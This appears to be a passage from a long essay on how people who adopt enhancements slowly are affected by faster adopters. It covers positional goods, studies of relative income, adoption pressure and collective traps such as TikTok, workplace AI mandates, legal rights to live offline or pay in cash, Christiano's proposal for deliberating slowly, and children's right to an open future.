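In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. In the formula, a person is indifferent between these worlds when *b* is 0.5, so the typical respondent's *b* was close to 0.5 and just above the point at which the slow adopter starts to lose.

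The answers depended heavily on the good in question. Robin Hanson's post *Mea Culpa* quotes the researchers' finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time the least. In a second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) repeated the exercise in France, with mostly similar results. According to the University of Vermont, a later survey by Solnick suggested that Americans want to be "just ahead" of their neighbours. All these people were answering questions about imaginary worlds and did not have to live with their choices. They may also have chosen rank for what they thought it would get them.

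Studies of real neighbours avoid that problem but can't easily isolate the effect of comparison. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Erzo Luttmer, 2005) matched interviews with about 10,000 Americans, conducted in two rounds several years apart, to earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as a similar rise in a person's own income raised it. Taken literally, this means that only relative income matters, so the slow adopter in the example would feel as if her income had fallen by 80% while everyone else's stayed the same. Luttmer controlled for local house prices, so more expensive housing probably doesn't explain the result.

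Other researchers have found much weaker effects, or the reverse. Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2016), in *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives*, combined a large Gallup survey with incomes in postal districts of about 7,500 people and metropolitan areas of about 850,000. People reported higher wellbeing if their district was richer but lower wellbeing if their metropolitan area was. Richer neighbours bring better parks and schools, while a richer region costs more to live in. When the researchers controlled for such effects, the harm from other people's incomes disappeared or became a benefit. However, poor people in poor districts reported lower wellbeing when their close neighbours were richer, so the benefits may not reach a slow adopter with little money.

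The size of the effect also seems to depend on what researchers mean by wellbeing. Ifcher and colleagues describe work by Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone, who compared the benefit of being richer than others with that of living where everyone is richer. When people rated their lives as a whole, living in a richer area was worth at most about 20% less than being richer oneself, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.25. When people said how happy they had felt the day before, those in richer states were no happier on average, as if only relative income counted. With these values, the slow adopter would rate her life as better than before but feel worse on an ordinary day.

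A neighbour's success can also be good news. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel, where drivers are encouraged when the next lane starts to move because they expect theirs to move soon. Ifcher and colleagues cite evidence of such an effect in the United States and in the formerly communist countries of Europe, but not in western Europe. The effect would help a lawyer who plans to take the upgrade in five years, since she can see from her colleagues' gains what to expect. It would not help a colleague who never wants the upgrade, and it wears off for the lawyer if her colleagues keep gaining for years and she does not.

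### Gaps far larger than any studied

The surveys concern gaps of two to one, and the neighbourhood studies mostly concern ordinary differences between American towns. None of these researchers observed people whose neighbours became ten times richer within a few years, let alone a thousand times. Their work can show that comparison matters when gaps are small, but a formula fitted to those gaps may fail for large ones.

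If the formula holds, the losses have no limit. With *b* at 0.5, a thousandfold rise in average income would leave the slow adopter 2.41 worse off, even if her own income had doubled. The formula could also understate the loss. Clark and colleagues use a second version in which the benefit of extra consumption shrinks to almost nothing, while the value of status does not diminish. A slow adopter who was already comfortable would then gain very little from doubling her income and still lose just as much in rank.

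People may stop comparing themselves with others who are too far ahead. *Where the streets have no name* reports an American experiment in which people were much more likely to compare their incomes with those of family, friends, co-workers and people their own age than with those of people on their street or in the country at large. The paper also finds that local incomes had no effect on wellbeing after controlling for a person's own income. According to *Relative Income and Subjective Wellbeing* (Grimes and Reinhardt, 2018), most studies find that comparisons with similar people in the same country matter most, though one found that people also compare themselves with other countries.

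The slow adopter's comparison group therefore matters at least as much as *b*. If all her friends are slow adopters whose incomes have also doubled, she gains 0.69. If her friends are the people she trained with, and all of them have taken the upgrade, she may feel the whole loss.

East Germany after reunification is a partial precedent. Clark and colleagues show that life satisfaction there rose considerably between 1991 and 2002 as incomes grew, even though East Germans lived beside much richer West Germans. But East Germans were catching up, whereas a slow adopter would fall further behind.

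### Which enhancements are positional

Height is an almost purely positional enhancement, and Bostrom has used it as an example. A taller man may have an advantage in pay or in finding a partner, but if everyone grew by ten centimetres, nobody would gain that advantage and everyone would need a longer bed. Exam rank is even more purely positional, since only one candidate can come first. Solnick argued similarly in Harvard Magazine that if looks are positional, each person who has cosmetic surgery raises the standard for everyone else.

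Health and understanding are valuable without any comparison to other people. A woman whose arthritis is cured can climb the stairs again whether or not her neighbours can, and someone who finally follows a proof gets the same pleasure when others follow it too.

Most enhancements benefit people both in absolute terms and relative to others. Bostrom and Sandberg argued in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that besides giving a competitive advantage, better thinking helps people run their own lives and can benefit society through discoveries. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued more broadly in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that critics were wrong to treat enhancement as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. He pointed to literacy, which made whole societies more productive. Conversely, Brighouse and Swift noted that even health is a "latent" positional good, because a healthy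 applicant has an edge over a sick one.

| Benefit | If everyone has it | What a person without it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Almost no gain | Standing, and some success in work and love |
| A higher exam rank | Impossible | The places that go to those who rank higher |
| Better memory | People enjoy more of what they read, and clients get better lawyers | Promotions, and perhaps pride in her own memory |
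| Health | Nearly the full gain | An edge in getting work |
| Understanding | The full gain, and others to discuss it with | Some standing in argument |

Buchanan's point suggests that slow adopters may gain more than it first appears, because they benefit from other people's upgrades. The lawyer without the upgrade may lose her partnership and still live longer because her doctor has it. But the benefits are spread thinly across everyone, while the losses fall on the people who compete directly with fast adopters. The losses could also fall on people who never wanted to compete. The man who refuses the cure for ageing may one day be the only person on his street who looks old, and living among neighbours who look 25 will affect how he sees himself.

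### Holding the fast back

One remedy is to forbid the upgrade, or to limit how much better than others anyone may become. Philosophers have a standard objection, called the levelling-down objection, to making people equal by taking from those who have more. If the only way to make a blind person and a sighted person equal is to blind the sighted one, doing so harms one of them and helps nobody.

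Brighouse and Swift thought the levelling-down objection, which says that taking from the better off helps no one, failed for positional goods. If the worth of one person's education depends on how much others have, then reducing the education of the best educated makes everyone else's education worth more. Tyssedal, following several earlier critics, replies with an example of ten people competing for three attractive jobs. If the government narrows the gaps in education but leaves the order unchanged, the same three people get the jobs. If it makes all ten equal, employers have to choose by some other means, and seven people still don't get one of the jobs.

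Tyssedal is right that levelling down creates no new jobs, but it can change who gets the existing ones. A rule that halved the strength of the memory upgrade would leave the lawyer ninth, while a complete ban would put her back in third place. The ban would benefit her at the expense of colleagues who lose both their better rank and their better memories, and of her clients, who would get worse lawyers.

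Narrowing the income gap might still protect the slow adopter's pride, even if it didn't change her rank. If a law held the rise in average income to fivefold instead of tenfold, then with *b* at 0.5 she would gain 0.35, but each person on the average income would lose 0.69. Such a law is hard to defend where slow adopters are few, and other remedies could help them with much smaller losses for others.

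### Taxes, payments and separate contests

In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank proposed treating the pursuit of rank like pollution, which governments can tax without banning the factory. A tax on very high spending would discourage people from buying things mainly to get ahead of others. This would work better for mansions than for memory upgrades. One lawyer may want the upgrade to win the partnership and another to remember her late father's stories, but both would pay the same tax. A superintelligence could perhaps tell their motives apart, but few people would want their taxes to depend on what it saw in their minds. It would be simpler to tax what people earn with an upgrade.

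The government could spend the money on things that people enjoy without comparing themselves to others, such as clean air, which slow adopters share with everyone else. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* cites work by Yew-Kwang Ng, who showed that if people care about relative income, governments should provide more public goods than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests.

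It could also pay slow adopters directly. In the example with *b* at 0.5, about $6,200 a year, or 1.5% of the new average income, would bring her back to where she started. With *b* at 1, it would take about $46,500, or 12%. These payments would be affordable if there were few slow adopters. Hardly anyone would stay slow just to collect them, because adopting brings a much larger gain. If Luttmer's result were literally true, though, only the full average income would be enough. Money can also make up for some losses better than others. It can replace a partner's salary, but a monthly cheque for being slow may remind her that she has fallen behind.

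Separate contests can protect people who adopt slowly from losing rank. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet people still hold a world championship and care who wins it. Boxing has weight classes, and a profession could have a ranking for people without upgrades. Each new ranking adds a first place, so the number of top ranks can grow. But this works when people care who is performing and not only how good the performance is. A client facing prison wants the lawyer most likely to win, so being the best lawyer without a memory upgrade would not be enough to get hired.

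### Whether an archipelago removes the loss

In a community of slow adopters, people compete only with each other in every part of life. Nozick thought people would feel better about themselves if society had no single agreed scale of success, because each could then find something they did well among people who valued it. In a village where nobody has a memory upgrade, a lawyer without one regains both her rank and a fair chance at the local partnership.

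How much it helps depends on how often she compares herself with outsiders. Suppose her village's incomes double along with hers while the outside average rises tenfold, and outsiders make up a share *s* of her comparisons. With *b* at 0.5, her wellbeing changes by 0.69 − 0.80*s*, so she is better off than before as long as *s* is below about 86%. If the outside average rises a thousandfold, that limit drops to about 22%. If the formula holds for gaps this large, people in a slow community would need either to think very little about their neighbours or to stop regarding them as people like themselves.

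The village could use a firewall to keep its members from comparing themselves with outsiders, but then they would be content partly because they did not know what they were missing. That contentment would be fragile. In Nozick's example, a single visitor was enough to change what a village basketball player thought of himself. It seems better to rely on people's ordinary habit of comparing themselves with friends and colleagues, which leaves them free to look outside. Amish farmers, for example, know that software engineers earn more, and nobody needs to hide it from them.

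Separation helps least with goods that every community wants. Richer outsiders could outbid a slow village for land or for an original painting, of which there is only one. Communities might also compete with each other for rank. *Stratified Utopia* suggests they would agree to limit this competition, because it would use up resources on both sides without changing which ranked higher. But that reasoning applies to evenly matched communities, and a slow village would be too far behind to compete.

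### Whether envy justifies limits on others

If the lawyer merely resents her colleague's memory, a law against the upgrade would restrict what someone else can do with their own brain because of how she feels. The same principle would give a lonely man grounds to object to his neighbours' happy marriage. Mill's rule that people may be restrained only to prevent harm to others would protect very little freedom if all such distress counted as harm. A benevolent superintelligence should still care that she is unhappy. It could help her find work she is proud of, or friends who do not measure her by her memory, without taking anything from her colleague.

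Frank argued that many losses of position meet Mill's test because they do more than hurt feelings. They do real harm to people who cannot easily avoid it. Frank (2005) gives the example of early famines, when there was always some food and it went to those who had more than others. People who cared about their relative position then did so out of fear of starving, not out of envy. A superintelligence that fed everyone would remove this reason for caring about rank, and guaranteed housing and medicine would remove several more.

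The slower lawyer could still miss the partnership, and that is a real loss. But somebody has to miss it under any rule. If the firm bans the memory upgrade to protect her, her colleague misses the partnership instead, and also goes without an upgrade she wanted for other reasons. A slow adopter has a much stronger claim to protection when falling behind would deprive her of something nobody needs to lose, such as a home, medical care or a vote. A superintelligence could guarantee her those without slowing anyone down.

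## Pressure to keep up with faster adopters

The lawyer who declined the memory upgrade might ask for it once eight of the ten lawyers at her firm have it, even though she likes the idea no better than before. Under an opt-in rule, her request is handled like any other because nobody forced her to make it. But her colleagues' choices have made it harder for her to refuse.

Early adopters can put pressure on everyone else in four ways. They can outcompete others for jobs or power, move to something that works better the more people use it, leave an old service with too few customers to survive, or change what people expect of a responsible adult. Several of these often happen together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

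### How other people's choices become pressure

Suppose all ten grocers in a town close on Sundays. One starts to open and wins customers who would otherwise have shopped at the others on Saturday. The other nine lose sales, so one by one they open too. Once all ten are open, each sells about as much as before, because the town eats no more. Shoppers have gained some convenience, but ten families have lost their day off, and none can take it back alone without losing customers. Political parties could face the same problem if upgraded strategists won elections, since a party that refused to use them might never govern again.

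A network effect means that a product or practice becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose a grandmother keeps in touch with her family by letter. Her son starts a group chat, which becomes more useful as each relative joins, and soon the family shares its news and makes its plans there. She loses touch because the conversation has moved to the chat, and she hears about a birthday lunch a week after it happened. Network effects don't always hurt people who stay out. She would have lost nothing if her relatives had used the chat only for jokes and kept writing to her. But if people with altered minds learned to share memories directly, their friends who still relied on speech could lose touch as the grandmother did.

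The old way of doing things can also disappear. Suppose a village bank branch costs £300,000 a year to run and serves 3,000 people, or £100 each. If 2,700 of them start banking by phone, the cost rises to £1,000 per remaining customer, and the bank closes the branch. The remaining 300 were not competing with anyone and may not have cared how their neighbours banked. Similarly, a man who refuses the cure for ageing could find that hardly any doctors still know how to treat the frail. A superintelligence could keep many old services going at little cost, so this should be the easiest pressure to relieve. The exception is activities that need other people to take part, such as a choir or a village dance.

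Finally, people's expectations change. In 1985 nobody blamed a man if his elderly mother could not reach him while he was out walking, but today his sister would ask why he had left his phone at home. Courts can turn such expectations into duties. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have avoided if they had heard the radio weather forecasts. A federal appeals court held in 1932 that the tugs should have carried working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. By that reasoning, a client might one day sue a lawyer for forgetting a precedent that an upgraded lawyer would have remembered. The lawyer would still be free to refuse the upgrade, but might not be able to get insurance without it.

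### Small differences that decide whether everyone adopts

People differ in how many others must adopt something before they do. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used an imaginary riot to show how much can depend on these thresholds. Suppose 100 people could take the memory upgrade. The first takes it regardless of what others do, the second takes it once one person has it, the third once two people have it, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. The first person's choice prompts the second, their two choices prompt the third, and eventually all 100 have the upgrade.

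Now suppose the person who was waiting for one adopter decides to wait for two. The enthusiast still takes the upgrade, but nobody else will follow a single adopter, so adoption stops at one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of adopters falls from 100 to 1. If the person with a threshold of 50 had waited for 51 instead, adoption would have stopped at 50 people.

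Someone who saw only the results would think that the first group loved the upgrade and the second disliked it, even though 99 of the 100 people had the same preferences in both. The number of adopters is therefore poor evidence of what people want. Nor can we tell people's reasons from their thresholds. A woman who waits for 60 others to adopt may be looking forward to joining her friends, or she may be holding out until refusing becomes too hard.

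Real groups are rarely so finely balanced, partly because people watch their friends and colleagues more than the total. But the example shows how hard it would be for a superintelligence to stay neutral. If it gave a free trial to one of the two people who are now waiting for two others to adopt first, and she kept the upgrade, the other 98 would follow. The superintelligence could foresee this, so even a small favour to one person would be a decision about the whole group.

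### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

People may fall into a collective trap, in which almost everyone adopts something because others have, even though most of them would prefer that nobody had it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for such a trap among American college students. Their main samples, from the summer of 2023, contained 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users.

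The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much users would need if all the other participating students at the university had also been invited to leave. Finally, they asked users to choose between keeping things as they were and having every participant leave, including themselves, and worked out how much each user would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone in the study to leave. They told students that they would act on some of the answers, so giving a false price could leave a student worse off.

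| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other participants were also invited to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off if all participants left | 60% | 46% |

By these answers, the average user is $24 worse off with TikTok than on a campus where nobody has it. Quitting alone would cost her another $55, leaving her $79 worse off, so it is sensible for her to stay even though she would prefer that nobody had the app. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid $65 on average for the others to leave, so users are not just imagining the harm to people who stay out.

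The evidence is weaker for Instagram. Slightly fewer than half of its users would have been better off without it, and the median user valued its existence at about $10. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which people can use without caring who else does, and students valued those positively even when everyone would lose them. The TikTok results are therefore unlikely to come from a general dislike of phones or from how the researchers asked the questions.

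Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also report in *Product market traps in social media* that among people who used a platform but wished it did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with the 60% who wanted a joint exit for four weeks. Some of that 60% may have wanted a temporary break with their friends rather than the end of TikTok.

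The sample probably exaggerates how many users feel trapped. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The students were also on their summer break, when they might have needed social media more because they saw less of each other.

Most importantly, no campus ever left together. The researchers promised to arrange a mass deactivation if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, but that never happened. They acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45% on average. The dollar figures therefore measure how students expected to feel about a month without the app, and nobody knows how they would have felt at the end of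 it.

When people give up a technology together, the alternatives can also become more valuable. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they quit alone. Slower ways of living may also be more appealing when people choose them together, since an evening without phones is more fun when friends put theirs away too.

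### Workers and AI

Some employers deliberately pressure their staff to keep up. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. Teams that wanted to hire would first have to explain why AI could not do the work. A few months later Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who missed his deadline to start using AI tools and had no good excuse.

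Employers still rarely require workers to use AI. SurveyMonkey (2026) found in August that 6% of workers were at companies that required it and 5% at companies that banned it. Another 34% could choose whether to use it, and 55% were at companies with no official policy. Informal pressure is much more common, including among entry-level and early-career workers, who have the least power to refuse. According to SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45% of them feel pressure to use AI in their jobs.

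*Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report on employers who set quotas for time spent on AI or for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, says in the report that people can use many tokens without producing much of value. His research suggests that a mandate can raise output at first but later leaves employees feeling devalued and using AI just to satisfy the rule. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes employees who exaggerate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. These exaggerations can spread the pressure, since a colleague who is waiting until half the office finds AI useful may start sooner if coworkers overstate its benefits.

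Managers influence adoption without giving orders. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Where employers provided AI, 78% of people who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. Part of this gap may exist because managers encourage AI where it is already useful. Among people who never used the tools, 46% preferred to keep working as they did and 43% had ethical objections, which encouragement would not remove. They could still act on those reasons because most American employees did not yet use AI regularly. In August, 32% used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

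British polls suggest that many people expect to use AI reluctantly, but the results are easy to overinterpret. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 48% of the public would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 43% expect to use AI and 26% do not expect to use it. The 48% and the 43% could be entirely different people. But even if all of the 26% are among the 48%, at least 22% of the public would rather avoid AI but do not say that they will. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), also from King's College London, surveyed 2,055 adults and found that 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

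None of these pollsters asked people whether they would give up AI if everyone else did, so the surveys are evidence of pressure but not of a collective trap. For example, a junior accountant might resent having to learn the software and still be glad that her profession uses it.

### Rights to live offline and pay in cash

A few governments have given slow adopters legal protection. In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024 with 91% in favour. These rights mainly bind the authorities, so a resident has grounds to object if a cantonal office accepts applications only through a website. They do much less about an employer who wants her to have a smartphone or friends who arrange everything in a group chat. Their effect will depend on later laws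 and court rulings.

Laws on cash reach further into private business. Massachusetts has required shops to accept cash since 1978, and New York City has required most shops to since 2020. In October 2024 Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash at staffed shops, for purchases up to 20,000 kroner. Only about 3% of payments in Norwegian shops were in cash in the years before the change, so the law protects a small minority, including people who cannot manage an app and anyone who needs to pay when the card network fails. Shopkeepers have to keep handling cash, and customers who pay by card bear part of the cost.

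These laws keep an old way of doing things available, which is the right remedy when the problem is that it is being withdrawn. They do not stop competition or make other people return to the old way. A right to pay in cash works well because the customer needs little more than a shopkeeper who will accept it. A right to send letters would do little for the grandmother, because she needs her family to write back.

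Many people also want protection from AI. In another British poll by King's College London, between 58% and 63% of people, depending on how the AI would be used, thought the National Health Service should tell patients in advance about its use of AI and let them opt out. The health service would then have to keep enough doctors who can work without AI. A superintelligence could help train them, but people would still have to want to become doctors.

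Regulators can also act against companies that make life harder for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand for its product without improving it, by making it worse to go without. TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, for example, and X hides full threads. They suggest that regulators examine features whose main purpose is to make non-users worse off. A rule against such features would leave enthusiasts with nearly everything they like about the platform, so it is easier to defend than a ban on the platform.

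### Christiano on reflecting slowly without losing influence

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way for people to take their time without losing power to those who hurry. He distinguished deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, campaign and fight wars. Competition rewards people for changing in whatever ways help them win. Christiano feared that it would speed up as AI systems took over and lead to a future humanity had never chosen.

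One solution is to pause competition until people have finished thinking. Christiano considered this very demanding, because it would mean stopping any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. He preferred to "decouple" competition from thinking. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI that reliably serves them. The AIs earn money, defend their owners and gain influence, while Alice and Bob think at a comfortable speed. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI how to use what it has gained. She never has to alter her mind to keep up, because after a while her own efforts would hardly affect the result.

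Decoupling works for things that an agent can hold on someone's behalf, so it would help with only part of the lawyer's problem. Her AI could protect her savings and political influence while she spends twenty years deciding about the upgrade. But it could not win her the partnership if the firm wants a human partner with an excellent memory, or keep her friends from moving their conversations elsewhere.

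Christiano thought that people need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but that talking also lets them manipulate each other, so Alice might hurry to become smarter than Bob just to avoid being fooled. They could think separately for a long time, but then they could not learn from each other. They could also agree not to race or manipulate each other, and larger communities could adopt similar rules, though he expected all of this to be messy.

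Slow talks also make it harder to agree on generous terms for the loser. At the start, neither Alice nor Bob knows whose AI will do better, so both have reason to promise to treat the loser well. If they negotiate at a human pace while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them will win before they agree, and the winner will have less reason to be generous. Christiano suggested that they could quickly make a minimal agreement, such as not looking at the result until they have settled the rest. People who want to go slowly would therefore still have to settle at least one thing fast. A benevolent superintelligence could make this easier by guaranteeing everyone a share of resources from the beginning.

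Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that people may need competition in order to think well. He argued that the European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, he suggested, beliefs might drift like fashions in clothing, since people hold them partly to impress others. He thought humanity could lose more than half of its potential value because people either never escaped bad ideas or told their AIs to make those ideas permanent.

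Christiano agreed that competition provides a useful check and admitted that losing it was frightening. A community with badly mistaken beliefs would normally lose ground to others, but under decoupling it could keep its full share of resources forever. He still expected much smaller losses than Dai did. He guessed that 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and that competition might prevent perhaps half of those losses. He guessed that another 10% would be lost to harder mistakes, which competition mostly would not prevent. He also saw little evidence that rich, secure societies go permanently backwards.

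Dai answered that he already saw people going backwards. Friends he had considered sensible had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and he could not talk them out of it. He asked why Christiano expected nearly everyone to recover from such beliefs eventually. His examples show that clever people can form badly mistaken beliefs within a few years, but they are too recent to show that the errors last.

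Competition would also eliminate a community that was right that a slower life is better, along with one that was wrong about medicine, because it selects for winning whether or not the winners are right. Christiano favoured a more precise remedy, which was to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, because he thought the greatest danger among the avoidable mistakes was that people would lock in a poor view. Such restrictions would leave a mistaken community free to change its mind without requiring it to hurry. They would not satisfy Dai, who worried that many people would never use that freedom.

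Christiano's best guess, held with little confidence, was that groups would quickly agree to protect slow adopters, who might then take years or decades to decide, from a huge competitive loss. This comes close to letting each person choose their own pace, but it depends on fast adopters accepting such terms while slow adopters still have something to bargain with.

### Coercion or other people's freedom

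People disagree about whether the lawyer who gives in has been coerced. Nozick thought a person's choice remains voluntary if others have narrowed her options only by doing what they had a right to do. He gave the example of 26 men and 26 women who all rank each other in the same order. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, and so on, until the last man and woman can marry only each other or nobody. Neither got the partner they hoped for, but the other 50 people wronged no one by marrying as they pleased. On this view, the lawyer's choice is voluntary because her colleagues also acted within their rights.

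The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected this account of freedom. He argued that a rightly convicted murderer is forced to stay in prison even though the guards have the right to keep him there. He concluded that a person is forced when she has no reasonable alternative, whether or not anyone has violated her rights.

Cohen seems right about what counts as being forced, and Nozick about who is to blame. If the lawyer would lose her home without the upgrade, she has no real choice, although none of her colleagues has done anything wrong. If her home were guaranteed, she could refuse, even if she lost the partnership as a result.

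Blame is more appropriate when someone makes refusal worse on purpose. An employer who needs upgraded lawyers may say so, but one who moves lawyers without upgrades to worse offices until they give in is threatening them. The same is true of a platform that hides messages from outsiders to make them join. A superintelligence could reasonably prohibit these tactics even if it otherwise let everyone change as fast as they liked.

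### Helping people to wait together

When people would prefer to wait, a superintelligence could help without forbidding anything. Suppose eight of ten lawyers would rather nobody took an upgrade, but each will hold back only if enough others do. The superintelligence privately asks each lawyer how many of the ten, including herself, would have to hold back for her to do so. If all eight answer "eight", it can tell them they have an agreement, and none of them has had to refuse first and risk being the only one.

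An agreement like this can collapse as easily as adoption can spread. If one of the eight will join only if nine people do, seven are left, too few for any of the others. The superintelligence could look for terms she would accept, such as waiting one year instead of five. It would have to offer those terms honestly, without using its persuasive powers to get the answer it wanted.

Knowing that others would like to wait does not always relieve the pressure to keep up. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average student still valued TikTok at $39 when told that the other participants would be invited to leave. Once everyone had left, many might have been tempted to return, and the others would have followed. The researchers therefore doubt that coordination alone would end the trap. The students would also need to make a binding commitment to stay off. A superintelligence that supplied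 the memory upgrade could enforce a similar commitment by withholding the upgrade from anyone who had signed until an agreed notice period ran out.

People are already trying milder versions. Some of the TikTok researchers have founded a company, Nomo, which works with retailers to encourage groups to spend time away from social media together. They have a commercial interest in the idea, though they say it may not catch on widely. By early 2026, 34 American states had restricted phones in schools by law, so that no pupil has to be the only one without a phone.

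Agreements to wait can also harm people outside them. If all the surgeons in a city agreed not to improve their skills so that they could feel less hurried, patients would die. Competition authorities punish companies for agreements of this kind. The grocers' case is milder, because shoppers lose only some convenience, and a joint break from TikTok has almost no effect on outsiders. A superintelligence would need to consider who else would be harmed before helping people make such an agreement.

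The two lawyers who want the upgrade pose a further difficulty because they have promised nothing. If the partnership goes to whoever remembers most, one of them will get it, and the eight will have to decide whether waiting is worth more to them than the chance of promotion. If the eight were worried only about losing touch with each other, or about what colleagues would think, they could ignore the other two and wait as long as they liked.

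## Children raised in slow or fast communities

A baby can't choose her own pace of change the way an adult can, so someone else has to choose it until she is old enough. By then, that person's choices will have influenced what she wants.

Suppose twin sisters are adopted by different families, one in a slow village where nobody takes the cure for ageing or the memory upgrade, and the other in a city where almost everyone has taken both. When they turn 18, a superintelligence offers them both changes and explains them fairly. The village twin declines because she has learned to see growing old as part of life, and the city twin accepts because she has never met anyone who grew old. Both understand the offer, and a fairer explanation would not change either answer. But each would probably have given the other's answer if she had been raised in the other's family.

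Asking the children later whether their parents chose well doesn't help much, since each judges by the values she learned at home. The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls the general difficulty the "liberal dilemma of childrearing". Raising children consists largely of shaping their values, but people are usually suspicious of anyone who imposes values on others. An opt-in rule doesn't resolve this, because a newborn can't opt in. If her silence counted as refusal, she would go without vaccines.

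### Feinberg's right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future", his name for a group of rights held in trust until they grow up. Children and adults share some rights, such as the right not to be hit. Only adults have others, such as the right to choose a religion, because small children cannot yet reason and decide as these rights require. Feinberg argued that people can still violate those adult rights in advance. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate the right she would later have to walk there.

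Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, reconstructs the argument in five steps:

1. Adults' rights to run their own lives protect certain choices.
2. If a right protects someone's choice, nobody else may make that choice without a very strong justification.
3. Children who grow into adults capable of running their own lives will have these rights.
4. Once they do, nobody may make the protected choices for them without such a justification.
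5. Therefore nobody may make those choices for them now without such a justification.

Millum objects to the last step because respecting people's choices means respecting what they decide at the time. In his example, Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen next week. His agreement is enough to give her permission, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. An infant has not yet made any decision to respect.

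The pen example doesn't quite settle the matter, because someone who hides a bomb with a hundred-year timer wrongs the people it kills, even if none of them is alive when he hides it. An act can therefore violate a right that nobody holds yet, if its effects last until somebody does. This explains why it is wrong to cut off the baby's legs, but not much more. An adult's right to choose a career forbids others to stop her, but it doesn't oblige them to have trained her for every career. Millum similarly points out that the right to own property doesn't entitle anyone to a particular piece of it.

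A child's right to an open future also demands more the more open that future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote that education should send a child into the adult world "with as many open opportunities as possible". Millum gives two examples of parents who close off an option. Graeme turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter, although a local sect admits only people who were baptised as infants. Shamina takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one foreign language fewer. Few people would say that either parent had violated their child's rights. Keeping every option open would also bankrupt parents or the state. Adults have a right to broadcast their political views on television, for example, so every child would need the means to do it.

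A superintelligence could pay for the music lessons, and perhaps for the television station, so cost would be a much weaker objection. But it could not give a child more than one childhood. The philosopher Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every option open, and that sampling many ways of life is no substitute for growing up in one. A girl who spent a month in each of 200 communities would have seen far more than either twin, but she would have no lifelong friends. The village twin has fewer options than her sister, but some of them are ways of living that the city doesn't offer.

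Most people who use Feinberg's phrase make a more modest claim, that a child should have a reasonable range of options and the skills to choose among them. Millum finds this plausible but notes that Feinberg's argument gives no way to tell which options belong in the range. In a later paper, *No right to an open future*, he argues that no distinctive right of this kind exists, and that any sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or other rights. He seems correct that the phrase can't decide hard cases. To judge whether the village parents wrong their daughter, one has to ask what she needs to decide for herself whether to stay or leave. Knowing that other ways of living exist and being able to think about them probably matter more than the number of careers open to her.

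Parents can also leave every option open and still influence which one their child will want. Millum points out that adults have no general right against such influence either. You may put a man off whisky by showing him evidence linking heavy drinking to cancer, but you may not hypnotise him without his consent. By the same standard, the village parents may teach their daughter to admire a natural lifespan, and the city parents may praise the upgrade, as long as neither damages the child's ability to reconsider. If the city parents had their child's brain altered so that quiet places always bored her, that would be much closer to hypnosis.

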